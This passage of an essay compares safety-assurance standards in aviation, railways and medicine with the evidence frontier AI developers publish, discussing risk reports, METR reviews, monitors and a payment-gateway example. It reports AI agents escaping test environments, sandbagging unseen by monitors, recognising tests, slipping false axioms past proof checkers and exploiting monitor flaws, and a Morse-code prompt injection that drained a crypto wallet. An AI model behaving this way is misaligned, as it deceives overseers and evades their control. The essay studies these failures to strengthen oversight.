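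Ruling out the extremes makes a great difference. If the assessor is also certain that p_A is at most 10⁻³ and p_B at most 0.1, the formula gives about 5 × 10⁻⁶. Extensive testing could come close to justifying that certainty about p_A, but it is much harder to see what evidence would justify it for p_B.

The monitors on aircraft need a slightly different calculation, because they watch a function that runs all the time. The rate of undetected failures is at most

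M + F_A × P_B

where F_A is the rate at which the monitored function becomes unsafe, P_B is the probability that the monitor is imperfect, and M is the rate of failures due to shared parts such as sensors. Littlewood and Rushby offer this as a mathematical basis for a suggestion in the aircraft guideline ARP4754, that a Level C function with a Level A monitor can together count as Level A. If F_A is 10⁻⁵ per hour, a P_B of 10⁻⁴ brings the product down to 10⁻⁹. With 10⁻³, the value they call modest and plausible, the product is 10⁻⁸, still ten times too high. The formula takes for granted that the monitor covers every dangerous situation and that a recovery function can respond.

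### The cost of needless activations

Adding a monitor reduces the number of missed failures, but the monitor may also activate when nothing is wrong. Suppose a monitor removes nearly all of a hazard that would otherwise cause a crash once in 100,000 hours. If one needless activation in 1,000 leads to a crash, the monitor makes the aircraft safer only if it activates needlessly less than once in 100 hours. If one in ten leads to a crash, the limit is once in 10,000 hours.

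Littlewood and Rushby give the example of American Airlines Flight 903, an Airbus A300 that stalled repeatedly in May 1997. A monitor treated any roll rate above 40° per second as faulty data. The stalling aircraft really was rolling that fast, so the monitor triggered a reset that blanked the instrument displays while the pilots were struggling to recover. The monitor worked as specified, so a proof of its code would not have prevented the reset.

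Suppressing false alarms can also suppress real ones. In February 2005, two engines of an Airbus A340 lost power because the tanks that fed them were empty, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. A separate computer monitored fuel levels, but the warning system ignored its low-fuel alarm unless both of the main fuel computers had failed. Littlewood and Rushby think the designers probably did this to avoid false alarms. They suggest monitoring how the fuel is distributed among the tanks, which could have revealed the problem earlier in the flight and seems unlikely to cause false alarms.

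### Putting a number on a flawed proof

All of these bounds require an estimate of the probability that a proof, or the component it covers, is flawed. Littlewood and Rushby consider values from 10⁻² to 10⁻⁴ credible for a simple, thoroughly verified component.

One possible justification is a track record. Littlewood and Strigini consider a method that has succeeded in all n of its previous uses. For an assessor with no earlier opinion of the method, the probability that the next use will fail is 1/(n + 2). An applicant would need 98 comparable products without a flaw to claim a failure probability of 10⁻², and 9,998 to claim 10⁻⁴. Verified systems such as seL4 and the software of Paris Métro Line 14 are too few and too different from one another to supply such a record.

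Littlewood and Rushby rely instead on the good service record of the most critical aircraft software. They argue that as failure-free hours accumulate, perfection becomes a better explanation of the record than a tiny failure rate. This is a good argument for a program that has flown unchanged for decades, but it applies to a new program only to the extent that the program resembles the old ones.

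Errors found in verified software at least show what the figure has to cover. *The Prover Is the Judge* (2026) describes security software that AI agents wrote and proved correct. One routine in FrodoKEM, a method for agreeing on encryption keys, always packed two bits into each number, which was right only for the smallest version of FrodoKEM. The specification contained the same mistake, so the proof succeeded, and only tests with known answers for the larger versions exposed it.

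Proof tools have bugs too. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) reports that fuzzing (running a program on huge numbers of generated inputs) revealed 50 bugs in Frama-C, the tool Airbus adopted for unit proof. Many bugs in a prover don't affect soundness, since they only make it crash or miss a valid proof. But fuzzing also found soundness bugs in commercial tools that engineers trust when they approve hardware designs. The suppliers have since fixed these bugs.

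A second checker helps, but its errors may be correlated with those of the first. The project in *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (2026) used two verified checkers for each format, and disagreements between them exposed errors that would otherwise have gone unnoticed. Reviewers still found a spurious proof and several defective specifications. Using different proof tools for the two checkers limits shared errors in their proofs but not in their specifications. *The Industrialization of Noise* (2026), a polemic against automated proof, describes how AI agents got false axioms past the auditing commands of the proof assistant Lean and an independent checker also missed errors. Those were deliberate attacks, so they are weak evidence about how often a proof written in good faith is wrong.

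We can't calculate how often proofs are flawed from these cases, because nobody has counted the sound proofs. Littlewood and Strigini thought in 1993 that assigning a probability of error to a proof was possible in principle but would be difficult in practice. They also noted that even if we knew a proof was wrong, we would not know whether the software failed often or almost never.

Daniels and Tudor reject the whole approach in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*. They dispute the claim that software fails randomly and that hardware failure statistics therefore apply to it. IEC 61508, a general standard for electronic safety systems, accepts such statistics, but DO-178C rejects them. Rushby answers that a fault causes a failure whenever certain circumstances arise, and that those circumstances have a probability. His answer is convincing for the failure rate of channel A,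 which testers can measure down to about 10⁻⁴, but it does not help with the probability that channel B is imperfect, which remains a judgement.

*The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (Ashmore, 2014) shows that developers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case. Ashmore doubts that doing so is practical in every case and therefore expects standards to omit quantification. Developers who only follow a standard may then miss opportunities to reduce risk.

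As the critics say, nobody can measure whether the probability of a flaw in a particular proof is 10⁻² or 10⁻⁴, but the bounds show that the difference sometimes hardly matters. In the reactor example, with C at 10⁻⁵, replacing 10⁻² with 10⁻⁴ lowers the total only from 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ to 1.0 × 10⁻⁵. The assessor would do better to look for requirements that the designers of both channels might have misunderstood.

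## What frontier AI developers offer as safety evidence, and who reviews it

Developers of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models, test their models, watch how they behave in use, and publish arguments that the risk of a catastrophe is low. They do not offer proofs that the models are safe. Some of the published documents are safety cases, which are arguments that a model is safe enough for a particular use. Others are risk reports, which contain the developer's estimate of the risk and the reasons for it. A reader can accept that estimate and still think the developer should not have released the model.

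*Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) is an early example of safety evidence from an AI developer. It reports a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk that a misaligned model, one that pursues aims its developers did not intend, would contribute substantially to a later catastrophe.

### Tests, monitors and security

Developers use capability tests to argue that a model cannot do something dangerous. If a model fails at each step of a serious cyberattack even with expert help, it is unlikely to carry out the whole attack alone. The argument depends on testers having seen the model's best performance. It fails if users later find better ways to prompt the model, or if the model did badly on purpose during testing.

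Alignment evaluations examine what a model does when it is able to misbehave. Testers might set a task that the model can finish only by breaking a rule, and count how often it breaks the rule. They assume that the model behaves the same way outside the test, but a capable model may notice that it is being tested and behave differently.

Monitoring continues after the tests. Typically, another AI model reads records of what an agent (a model that uses software tools to carry out tasks by itself) has done and flags suspicious ones for people to examine. Some monitors block an action before it happens. Others read the record afterwards, when staff can still undo some kinds of harm but not a leak of confidential data.

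Security measures restrict what a model can reach. Developers guard the model's weights against theft, run agents in sandboxes (closed-off computing environments), and have someone review an agent's code before it is used. These measures do not depend on the model's aims, but they require a sandbox without gaps.

### Anthropic's argument in August 2026

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) covers misalignment, the automation of AI research, and chemical and biological weapons. The argument about misalignment is the most formal of the three. It rests on eight claims:

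- The models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, which would let them do harm unnoticed.
- The expected harm from known misalignment is low.
- Severe misalignment that affects a model's behaviour everywhere, and that nobody has detected, is very unlikely.
- The expected harm from undetected misalignment that appears only in some contexts is low.
- Safeguards are likely to prevent a catastrophe from known misalignment or from the kind that appears only in some contexts.
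- Safeguards are "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe from undetected misalignment that is pervasive.
- Anthropic has considered enough of the ways in which harm could happen.
- The risk that somebody has deliberately made a model misaligned is low.

For undetected, pervasive misalignment, the argument has the same form as the bound for a proof and a monitor:

P(catastrophe) ≤ P(the misalignment exists) × P(the safeguards do not stop it)

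Anthropic uses words instead of numbers. If "very unlikely" meant 2% and "somewhat likely" meant that the safeguards would work 60% of the time, the bound would be 0.02 × 0.4 = 0.8%. If the chance of such misalignment were really 20%, the bound would be 8%. Safeguards that work only a little more often than not can't reduce the risk much, so nearly everything depends on the claim that the misalignment is very unlikely to exist. Anthropic supports that claim in four ways:

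| Support | Anthropic's judgement of undetected, pervasive misalignment | What could undermine it |
|---|---|---|
| Experience with earlier Anthropic models | Unlikely | Capabilities and tendencies may change suddenly as models grow |
| Experience with training designed to be adversarial | Somewhat unlikely | Accidental misalignment may look different |
| The particular training that these models received | Somewhat unlikely | Mistakes in training |
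| An alignment assessment of the models | Unlikely | Models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes |

The limitations Anthropic lists for this argument include sudden changes with scale and models recognizing tests. Four moderately reassuring pieces of evidence can add up to "very unlikely" only if no single flaw could make them all falsely reassuring. For example, a model that hid its aims well would pass the alignment assessment, and if earlier models had also hidden theirs, experience with them would be just as reassuring.

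In *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on the document, Mowshowitz discusses several lapses, including training that put grading pressure on the models' written reasoning. Monitors often rely on that reasoning, but a model rewarded for reasoning that looks good may learn to write what a grader likes instead of what led to its decision. In another lapse, agents with access to sensitive resources ran without monitoring.

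SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) notes that Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from "very low" in February to "low" in August because of cybersecurity incidents involving its models. Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed in 2026 that AI agents had left their test environments and gained access to outside systems.

The way Anthropic found its own incidents is evidence about its monitoring. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that a first search of about 141,000 transcripts found three incidents but missed some of the relevant records. Staff found a fourth incident in August, seven months after it happened, while collecting transcripts to give to an outside evaluator. A search of roughly 481 million transcripts then found no others as serious. Anthropic can evidently search its records thoroughly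 once it knows what to look for, but these searches don't show that it can notice an incident when it happens.

### METR's verdict

The outside evaluator was METR, a nonprofit that assesses frontier models. In October 2026, three of its staff, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, reviewed the misalignment argument in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from the internal version of the report and call their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but did neither.

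Their best guess was that Anthropic was right and the risk was low. They agreed mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. Limited capability is a sound reason for confidence in the models of July 2026, since even a model inclined to do serious harm is not very dangerous if it lacks the skill. But this reason weakens as models become more capable.

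Jurkovic and colleagues found the rest of the argument "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. This is a more damaging criticism than it may sound, because a test that gives the same answer either way provides almost no evidence. Suppose a reader starts with a 10% suspicion that the risk is high. Suppose also that Anthropic's methods would return "low" 95% of the time when the risk is low and 80% of the time when it is high. After seeing the answer "low", the reader should still have a suspicion of

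(0.1 × 0.8) / (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.95) ≈ 8.6%

The reviewers also saw examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, which led them to think the monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic acknowledges that its monitors do not cover everything its agents do. Researchers read about 50 records a week after automated filters reduce the number of alarms. A METR employee who spent three weeks attacking the system earlier in the year found several new weaknesses, and Anthropic has fixed some of them.

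In November, OpenAI reported in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (2026) that its GPT-6 Astra model had done worse work on some safety research without saying so, and that its monitors had mostly missed this. Anthropic had argued in August that safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe from "diffuse sandbagging", which is deliberate underperformance spread over many tasks. OpenAI's result shows that this kind of behaviour can get past a leading developer's monitors, but it does not refute Anthropic's claim, because it concerns another company's model and no catastrophe followed.

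Earlier, in March, METR (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 was very low, but it considered several of the supporting claims weak. It based its agreement partly on the weeks of public use without a major incident.

In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February argument that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. Anthropic had relied on a survey of how its staff used the model. METR objected that the sample was too small, that the questions were too coarse, and that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". It added that AI could speed up research to a dangerous degree long before fully automating it. METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion based on the report alone, but it agreed because of its own tests and the absence of any public sign that the model had automated a key field.

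By August, Anthropic was treating it as a warning sign if AI progress became twice as fast as it had been before AI began to help. Anthropic reported, with less confidence than before, that it had not reached this threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again accepts that the catastrophic risk was low, but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold.

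METR had much better access for this work, but readers cannot check most of its reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. The evaluators could publish their main conclusions and a table describing what they had to leave out. They add that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, which is a reason for more people to see it.

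### Assessors inside the companies

On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced that it was giving a six-person METR team access similar to an employee's. The team has company equipment and desks in the office. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company wants the public to hold it accountable, but some of the relevant information is commercially sensitive or could help malicious actors. Instead of releasing this information to the public, Anthropic lets evaluators see it and publish their conclusions. Evaluators must have the expertise to recognise misleading test results and may not own shares in the company.

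Under the new terms, Anthropic can require narrow redactions but cannot veto METR's reports. OpenAI made similar agreements in November with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, according to its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026). OpenAI may redact confidential information and ask to delay publication.

EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) cites Irene Solaiman, head of policy at the AI company Hugging Face, who thinks that expertise and repeatable tests matter to a good assessment, as well as access. A test that another team can repeat is especially valuable when the underlying evidence is secret.

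Outside testers can also discover behaviour that a developer needs to explain. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5 went beyond the intended scope in nine of 43 runs of a cybersecurity test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* presents a pilot study of the risks from AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI use internally. Assessing the companies together makes it harder for any one of them to choose the questions, but they took part voluntarily.

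### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if it was trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations. Providers of models that pose systemic risk must evaluate them, including by trying to make them misbehave. They must also assess and reduce the systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the models against theft and attack.

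A code of practice from July 2025 gives the details. A provider that signs it writes a safety framework and sends the European Commission's AI Office a report on each such model. The report must justify why the remaining risks are acceptable and describe the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold, which is close to a list of assumptions. In most cases the provider must also bring in independent evaluators. Signing is voluntary, but a provider that does not sign must show by other means that it complies with the Act.

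Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce these duties by evaluating models itself, restricting their sale, and imposing fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (The Next Web, *The EU can now inspect AI models*, 2026). Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as early as that month over their agents' escapes from test environments. Some lawyers argue that the Act's research exemption places such tests outside the Commission's authority. If they are right, the law applies to a model only once it goes on the market, by which time staff may have used it for months.

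California's law on frontier AI, SB 53, has applied since January 2026. Large developers must publish a safety framework and follow it, and summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk when they release a model. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days, and send it summaries of the risks from using their models internally. Penalties can reach $1 million per violation. New York has passed a similar law, the RAISE Act.

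A law that requires a company to follow its own safety framework is only as strict as that framework. In an exchange reproduced in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the policy advocate Nathan Calvin criticised Anthropic for writing a separate, weaker "frontier compliance framework" with no binding provisions on internal use. He also objected that Anthropic's voluntary policy no longer commits the company to slow down or stop unilaterally if it cannot adequately assure safety. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended both decisions as necessary for flexibility.

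None of these laws amounts to certification. An airliner may not carry passengers until an authority has approved the evidence for its design, and a neural network in its flight controls would have to satisfy EASA's rules for learned components. A frontier developer decides when its own evidence is good enough, and the authorities can intervene afterwards. The laws also don't define how low a risk must be or how strong the evidence of that must be.

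### Objections from safety engineers

Feakins and colleagues, who work on safety assurance at the University of York, argue that AI researchers have borrowed the name "safety case" without most of the method. Their main objection is that frontier developers typically start the safety case once a model is finished, and argue that the model is safe because testers have found nothing seriously wrong with it. Aircraft engines, by contrast, are safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout development, and tests confirm the result.

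This criticism only partly applies to Anthropic's report, because the company updates the report every few months and includes an argument about how it trained the models. But reviewing a training process after it has finished is different from identifying a hazard beforehand and changing the process to remove it. A developer taking the second approach might exclude dangerous biological data from training instead of training the finished model to refuse questions about it.

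The critics also find faults in the arguments themselves. In one published template, the claim that a model poses no risk of new kinds of cyberattack rests directly on test results, with no step explaining why those results are enough. The critics also question the practice of counting only catastrophes, such as thousands of deaths or billions of dollars in damage. They ask whether a model that learns the wrong goal becomes a hazard only once it could kill enough people, and who decides that.

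Borrowing more of the method would still leave some problems unsolved. British safety law often requires a risk to be "as low as reasonably practicable", so a company may stop reducing it when the cost of going further would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. Feakins and colleagues recommend this principle for AI, but note that the severity of human extinction appears to be infinite. Hardly any cost of preventing it would then be disproportionate, so the principle would give a developer no obvious place to stop. Frontier AI also lacks the established standards from which engineers in other fields derive detailed safety requirements.

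The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt has objected to safety cases altogether, arguing that they have bad "epistemic effects" and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues answer that a proper safety case is a way of collecting evidence about risks throughout development. This describes safety cases at their best, but their worked example covers only two dangers, deceptive models and help with weapons of mass destruction, and draws its evidence from existing research. It therefore does not yet show that their approach would reveal a problem that a report like Anthropic's would miss.

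They doubt that formal methods will help much, since engineers have long questioned whether these methods are practical even for modest software, and a general-purpose neural network is far more complex.

### Guaranteed safe AI

Other researchers think proof should be central. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes a family of methods with three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect the world. A specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces a checkable proof that the AI satisfies the specification according to the world model. The guarantee may be a limit on a probability, such as a chance of harm below one in a million.

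In some versions, the AI proposes a plan with a proof that the plan is safe, and a small trusted program rejects any plan whose proof is missing or wrong. Nothing then has to be proved about the neural network itself, so it can be complex and untrustworthy, as an autopilot can be under run-time assurance.

Suppose an AI plans the electricity supply for ten districts, and a substation overloads only if demand in all ten exceeds the forecast on the same day. Each district exceeds its forecast on 1% of days. If the world model treats the districts as independent, the verifier can prove that the chance of an overload is

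0.01¹⁰ = 10⁻²⁰ per day

But if a heatwave raises demand everywhere at once on one day in a hundred, the true probability is about 10⁻². That is 10¹⁸ times the guaranteed figure, even though the proof contains no error.

The usual objection to guaranteed safe AI is that nobody can validate the world model and the specification for the dangers that matter most. Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, argues that proofs are guarantees about symbols and not about the world, that the threats people worry about are too complex to model, and that nobody could measure the starting conditions precisely enough. For the substation, engineers know the laws of electricity and can define an overload. For an assistant that advises millions of people, the world model would have to predict what those people do with the advice, and the specification would have to define harm.

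Supporters can reply that a world model doesn't have to be exact if it is conservative. In the example, a cautious modeller would assume nothing about how demand in the districts is related. The verifier could then prove only, and correctly, that the chance of an overload is at most 1%. The operator would reject the plan or build a bigger substation. A monitor could also detect demand rising in several districts at once and switch to a safer plan.

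This reply works for the power supply, where caution reduces capacity somewhat and the operator knows which quantities to be cautious about. It is much less convincing for a general-purpose assistant. A world model that allowed for everything a person might do with an answer would rule out nearly all answers, and a less cautious one would again depend on the assumptions that nobody can check. The approach is therefore most promising for AI systems with a narrow job and for simple, well-defined limits on what a general system may do.

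### When proofs become cheap

Another objection used to be that proofs took too much work. The original proof of seL4 took about 20 person-years for some 8,700 lines of code (Klein, Elphinstone et al., *seL4*, 2009). In *Provably Safe Systems* (2023), Tegmark and Omohundro expected AI to remove this obstacle by searching for the proofs.

Events in 2026 support them on this point. In November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. The company's AI had found the proof with his guidance. It consisted of 17 million lines in the language of the proof assistant Lean. The Lean community certified it as correct the next day, as it describes in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). If AI can produce a proof like that, the labour of proving ordinary software correct should no longer be the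 main obstacle.

Lean checked every step of the proof, so nobody had to read all 17 million lines. People still had to confirm that the statement being proved was the Riemann hypothesis, which is fairly easy because the statement is short and mathematicians have agreed on its meaning for more than a century. There is no agreed formal way to state that an AI system will not harm anyone, so a valid proof could establish the wrong claim. This happened on a smaller scale with the FrodoKEM routine, which AI agents proved correct against a mistaken specification.

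Proofs that are quick to produce can still help people find the assumptions that matter. An engineer could drop the assumption that the ten districts are independent, ask for a new proof, and learn within hours that the guarantee depends on it. Doing this for every assumption would once have taken far too much work. Developers could also get proofs for software with a clear specification, such as the sandboxes that confine their agents. But finding out whether demand in the ten districts rises together still requires years of grid records.

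## Which evidence standards carry over to frontier AI

Even if AI makes proofs easy to produce, a frontier developer still needs to know what other evidence an assessor would want. Assessors in the older industries differ on this.

| Industry | Does a proof earn credit? | How do companies record and support assumptions? | How reliable must a monitor be? | Who reviews independently? | What follows a change? |
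|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Civil aircraft | Yes, for set objectives, though some tests stay mandatory | The applicant describes and justifies each one | As a safety assessment determines, up to Level A | The authority, helped by approved engineers at the manufacturer | The manufacturer reports changes that affect what it told the authority |
| Railways | It can replace unit tests, and the software standard highly recommends formal methods at SIL 4 | As written conditions that the next company must meet or pass on | As reliable as the protected function requires, up to SIL 4 | An independent safety assessor | The whole software standard applies to a major change, one clause to a minor one |
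| Medical devices (FDA) | It is admissible, but on no set terms | In the assurance case, and for insulin devices in matching specifications | No set level, but the manufacturer justifies each alarm | The FDA | A new submission, unless an approved plan covers the change |
| Industrial robots | The standard supplies a distance formula instead | As conventional values, such as a walking speed of 1.6 m/s, with protected settings | Level d or SIL 2 for most robots | Usually nobody, but an outside body for self-evolving safety components from 2027 | A new assessment if the change is a "substantial modification" |
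| Automated vehicles | Only as part of a safety case | The developer chooses values and tracks them in service | As the carmakers' scale requires, up to ASIL D | An approval authority in Europe, while US manufacturers certify their own vehicles | Monitoring continues, and the developer revises the case if data contradict it |

None of these industries accepts a proof as the only evidence for a whole product. Christensen and colleagues cite a review of certification for machine learning that reached a similar conclusion: proof, runtime monitoring and architectural limits each satisfy only some of the objectives. Four demands recur in most of the table:

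- write down each assumption and make somebody responsible for it;
- make the monitor as reliable as the possible harm requires;
- have someone outside the development team examine the evidence;
- examine it again after a change.

The industries differ more in what evidence they rely on and who is responsible for it. Aviation has the most detailed rules for when a proof can replace tests. The FDA asks for a written argument and lets the manufacturer choose much of the evidence. Railways pass unresolved assumptions to the user as conditions, and vehicle rules rely heavily on data from the road. Several of these industries use written arguments. Hobbs (2015), in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*, notes that the car standard ISO 26262 and the railway standard both require a safety case.

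A frontier developer could pick standards selectively from this table and end up with very little evidence. For example, it could adopt the written argument used for medical devices without the clinical trials, and the in-service monitoring used for vehicles without the approval that precedes it in Europe.

### An agent that can make only approved payments

Suppose a company lets an AI agent order supplies and pay invoices. An employee approves each invoice, and the approval fixes the payee and the amount. The agent sends payment requests to a gateway, a small program that holds the bank credentials and releases a payment only if it matches an approval. The developer claims that the agent can make only approved payments.

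The developer has proved that the gateway releases only approved payments. The claim is that every payment the agent brings about is approved. This follows if all of those payments go through the gateway. If the agent finds a company card number in an old email and uses it to make an unapproved payment, the proved statement is still true but the claim is false.

*Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026) describes an attacker who hid a transfer instruction in Morse code and had the chatbot Grok decode it. Grok passed the instruction to Bankrbot, a bot with access to a crypto wallet, and Bankrbot sent the attacker tokens worth about $150,000. A gateway that checked only the payment, against a list of permitted payees, could have blocked the transfer without detecting the hidden instruction.

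DO-333 requires a formula to represent the informal requirement conservatively, so an aviation assessor would first examine how the formula represents the word "approved". Suppose someone approves a $200 hotel bill, the agent pays it, and the bank's reply gets lost. If the agent tries again, both $200 payments match the approval. The specification therefore has to allow only one payment per approval and define whether the $200 includes fees. Companies' published protocols for agent payments don't settle such questions well. *A Formal Analysis of Agent Payment Protocols* (2026) reports violations of security properties and that the relations between authorisation, payment, settlement and delivery remain largely implicit.

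The assessor would then want a sound proof, evidence that the running program matches the proved model, and tests. A developer could supply much of this today. In *TrustBound*, Nandi, Bose and colleagues (2026) used Lean to verify a model of a payment service for AI agents. They removed eight premises from the proofs one at a time, and Lean rejected all eight altered versions, so the proofs depended on those premises. They also wrote a working service in Python and ran it through six scenarios, and Lean confirmed that each recorded history fitted the model. An aviation assessor would probably find this check too weak, because six histories do not show that the program always follows the model. Tests with several workers running at once did expose a conflict that arose when the service read the payment provider's replies out of order.

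AWS, Amazon's cloud business, announced the general release of a commercial gateway in *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026). According to *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows*, the gateway blocks every request that no policy permits, and automated analysis detects policies that permit everything or nothing. But AWS describes enforcement only for traffic "routed through the Gateway", so the customer must still ensure that P ⊆ R.

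### Who makes sure there is no other way to pay

A railway assessor would turn P ⊆ R into an application condition, because the gateway's developer cannot know what other cards and accounts the customer has. The condition might read: "The agent cannot reach any credential that can move money, other than through the gateway." The customer would have to show that it meets this condition before using the agent.

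*Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) proposes similar bookkeeping for a system in which an agent must supply a proof with every action. It labels each supporting condition as proved, answered for by a named party, made less likely to fail by tests or monitoring, or accepted as a risk. For a payment module, the provider might answer for accepting only payments sent through the protected account. These labels are more explicit than most of what frontier developers publish, but they show only who should have evidence, not whether the evidence is good.

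The gateway's own records cannot prove the assumption that no payment bypasses the service. Nandi and colleagues compare two histories with identical records, one of which also contains a payment that bypassed the service. An auditor who sees only those records must reach the same verdict on both. The bank statement is an independent source. If staff compare it with the gateway's log every night, they will find any payment from that account that bypassed the service, but only after the money has gone.

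A design limit would help more. If the agent pays from a separate account that holds $5,000 and has no overdraft, a bypass on that account can cost at most $5,000 before the nightly check. The limit disappears if the company tops up the account automatically. It also doesn't cover payments made with the card number in the old email, a subscription the agent signs up for with a bill due next month, or a payment the agent asks a colleague to make by hand. An assessor would have to ask whether "payment" should include the last two.

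The required reliability of the gateway would depend on the worst loss, but no standard specifies which assurance level a $5,000 or $5 million loss requires. Putting the gateway in a separate program would not be enough to establish its reliability. *Certifiable State Integrity Should Be Built from Local Validity, Not Global Scale* (2026) points out that separating a monitor from the system it watches does not by itself earn an integrity level. Engineers also have to analyse shared processors, memory, power and communications. For an agent, they would also have to analyse shared permissions, because an agent that maintains the company's software might be able to edit the gateway.

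R ⊆ A still holds after a change of model because its proof does not depend on the agent. ASTM wanted the same advantage for aircraft functions that manufacturers keep improving. P ⊆ R is less secure. It still holds for a better model if no other credential exists within the agent's reach, but it may fail if it held only because last year's model never looked in the old mailbox.

Changes to the gateway's rules also need checking, and existing tools do this well. In an example from AWS, a shop's policy excludes limited-edition products from bulk discounts. Someone adds a condition so that the exclusion applies only to orders above 200 units. An order for 73 units now gets the discount, even though the new text looks stricter. The automated comparison reports that the new policy is more permissive.

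The developer could therefore offer a proof, tests, a written condition, an independent reconciliation and a record of changes. But frontier AI has no authority to approve this evidence, no set level for the gateway to meet, and no rule specifying which tests the proof replaces. A developer can hire an outside reviewer, as frontier companies have done with METR, but the reviewer would have to invent the acceptance standard as well as apply it.

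### Where the analogy is weakest

The payment claim is unusually easy to state because a payment has a payee and an amount. Feakins and colleagues say it is still unclear which hazardous events a frontier developer should identify. The FDA built its hazard lists from experience with pumps that all do much the same job. Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* that an agent based on a language model can fail in open-ended ways, so engineers cannot list every possible failure at the design stage.

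They nevertheless propose an operational design domain for such agents that limits which tools an agent may use and how long it may act before a check. In their example, a care robot must visit rooms 12, 15 and 18. The system blocks the visit to room 15, which is closed for a clinical procedure, and limits the robot's speed in a dim corridor. This approach is sensible for an agent with a fixed job but much harder to apply to a general assistant.

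Fallbacks are also difficult to carry over to AI agents. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* gives emergency braking, hovering and restricted speed as examples for vehicles and drones. Refusing a payment is similar, but it does not undo what has already happened. Nandi and colleagues explain that pausing an agent does not recall a request their service has already sent, so a hotel payment may go through minutes later. The service first stops admitting new payments, then tracks each outstanding one until it can no longer execute. Refusal may also do harm, for instance if the blocked payment was an insurance premium. An agent halfway through moving a hospital's records to a new system has no obvious safe action, since stopping could leave doctors with incomplete records.

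Frequent model changes make statistical evidence hard to keep current. To support a claim that an agent tries to get round the gateway in fewer than one task in 100,000, testers would need about 300,000 tasks without an attempt. At 5,000 tasks a day this takes 60 days, and testers must start again with each new model. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* describes how engineers can replace a component that has explicit contracts without verifying the whole system again, provided the new component meets the same contracts. The gateway has such a contract, but nobody has written one for a language model's tendency to look for card numbers.

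The calculation also assumes that the agent does not recognise the tests. The agent may also look for flaws in its monitor, which would undermine the bound for a complex channel with a possibly perfect backup. That bound multiplies the probability that the complex channel fails by the probability that the backup has a flaw. It holds only if a flaw in the backup does not make the complex channel fail more often. Suppose testers see the agent attempt an unapproved payment in one task in 10,000, and there is a 1% chance that the gateway, which serves as the backup, has a flaw. The bound is then 10⁻⁶ per task. If the agent would discover such a flaw and exploit it in one task in ten, the true figure is 0.01 × 0.1 = 10⁻³, a thousand times higher.

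An agent can also influence the approvals. If it writes the summary that a busy manager reads before approving an invoice, it can get a bad payment into A without touching the gateway. A monitor that compares payments with approvals would not detect this.

Companies may want a second AI model to judge whether an invoice is genuine. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* allows for this kind of judge. In its travel example, the parties agree on a model and a prompt for rating hotels, and the agent may book only hotels rated at least 7 out of 10. The proof establishes that the recorded rating is at least 7, but not that the hotel is good. *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (2026) makes the same distinction for a gate that controls changes to cloud infrastructure. The gate enforces its procedure, but the AI judgement it relies on remains probabilistic.

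Grosvenor, Zemlyansky and colleagues (2026), in *GURU*, add that a second model often shares the first one's training lineage and blind spots. They work for a company that builds an alternative, but their point agrees with what Knight and Leveson found for separately written programs. A learned monitor can reduce the number of bad payments, but it could not currently meet the assurance level that aviation would demand of the last safeguard against a catastrophe.

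### The case for importing the standards

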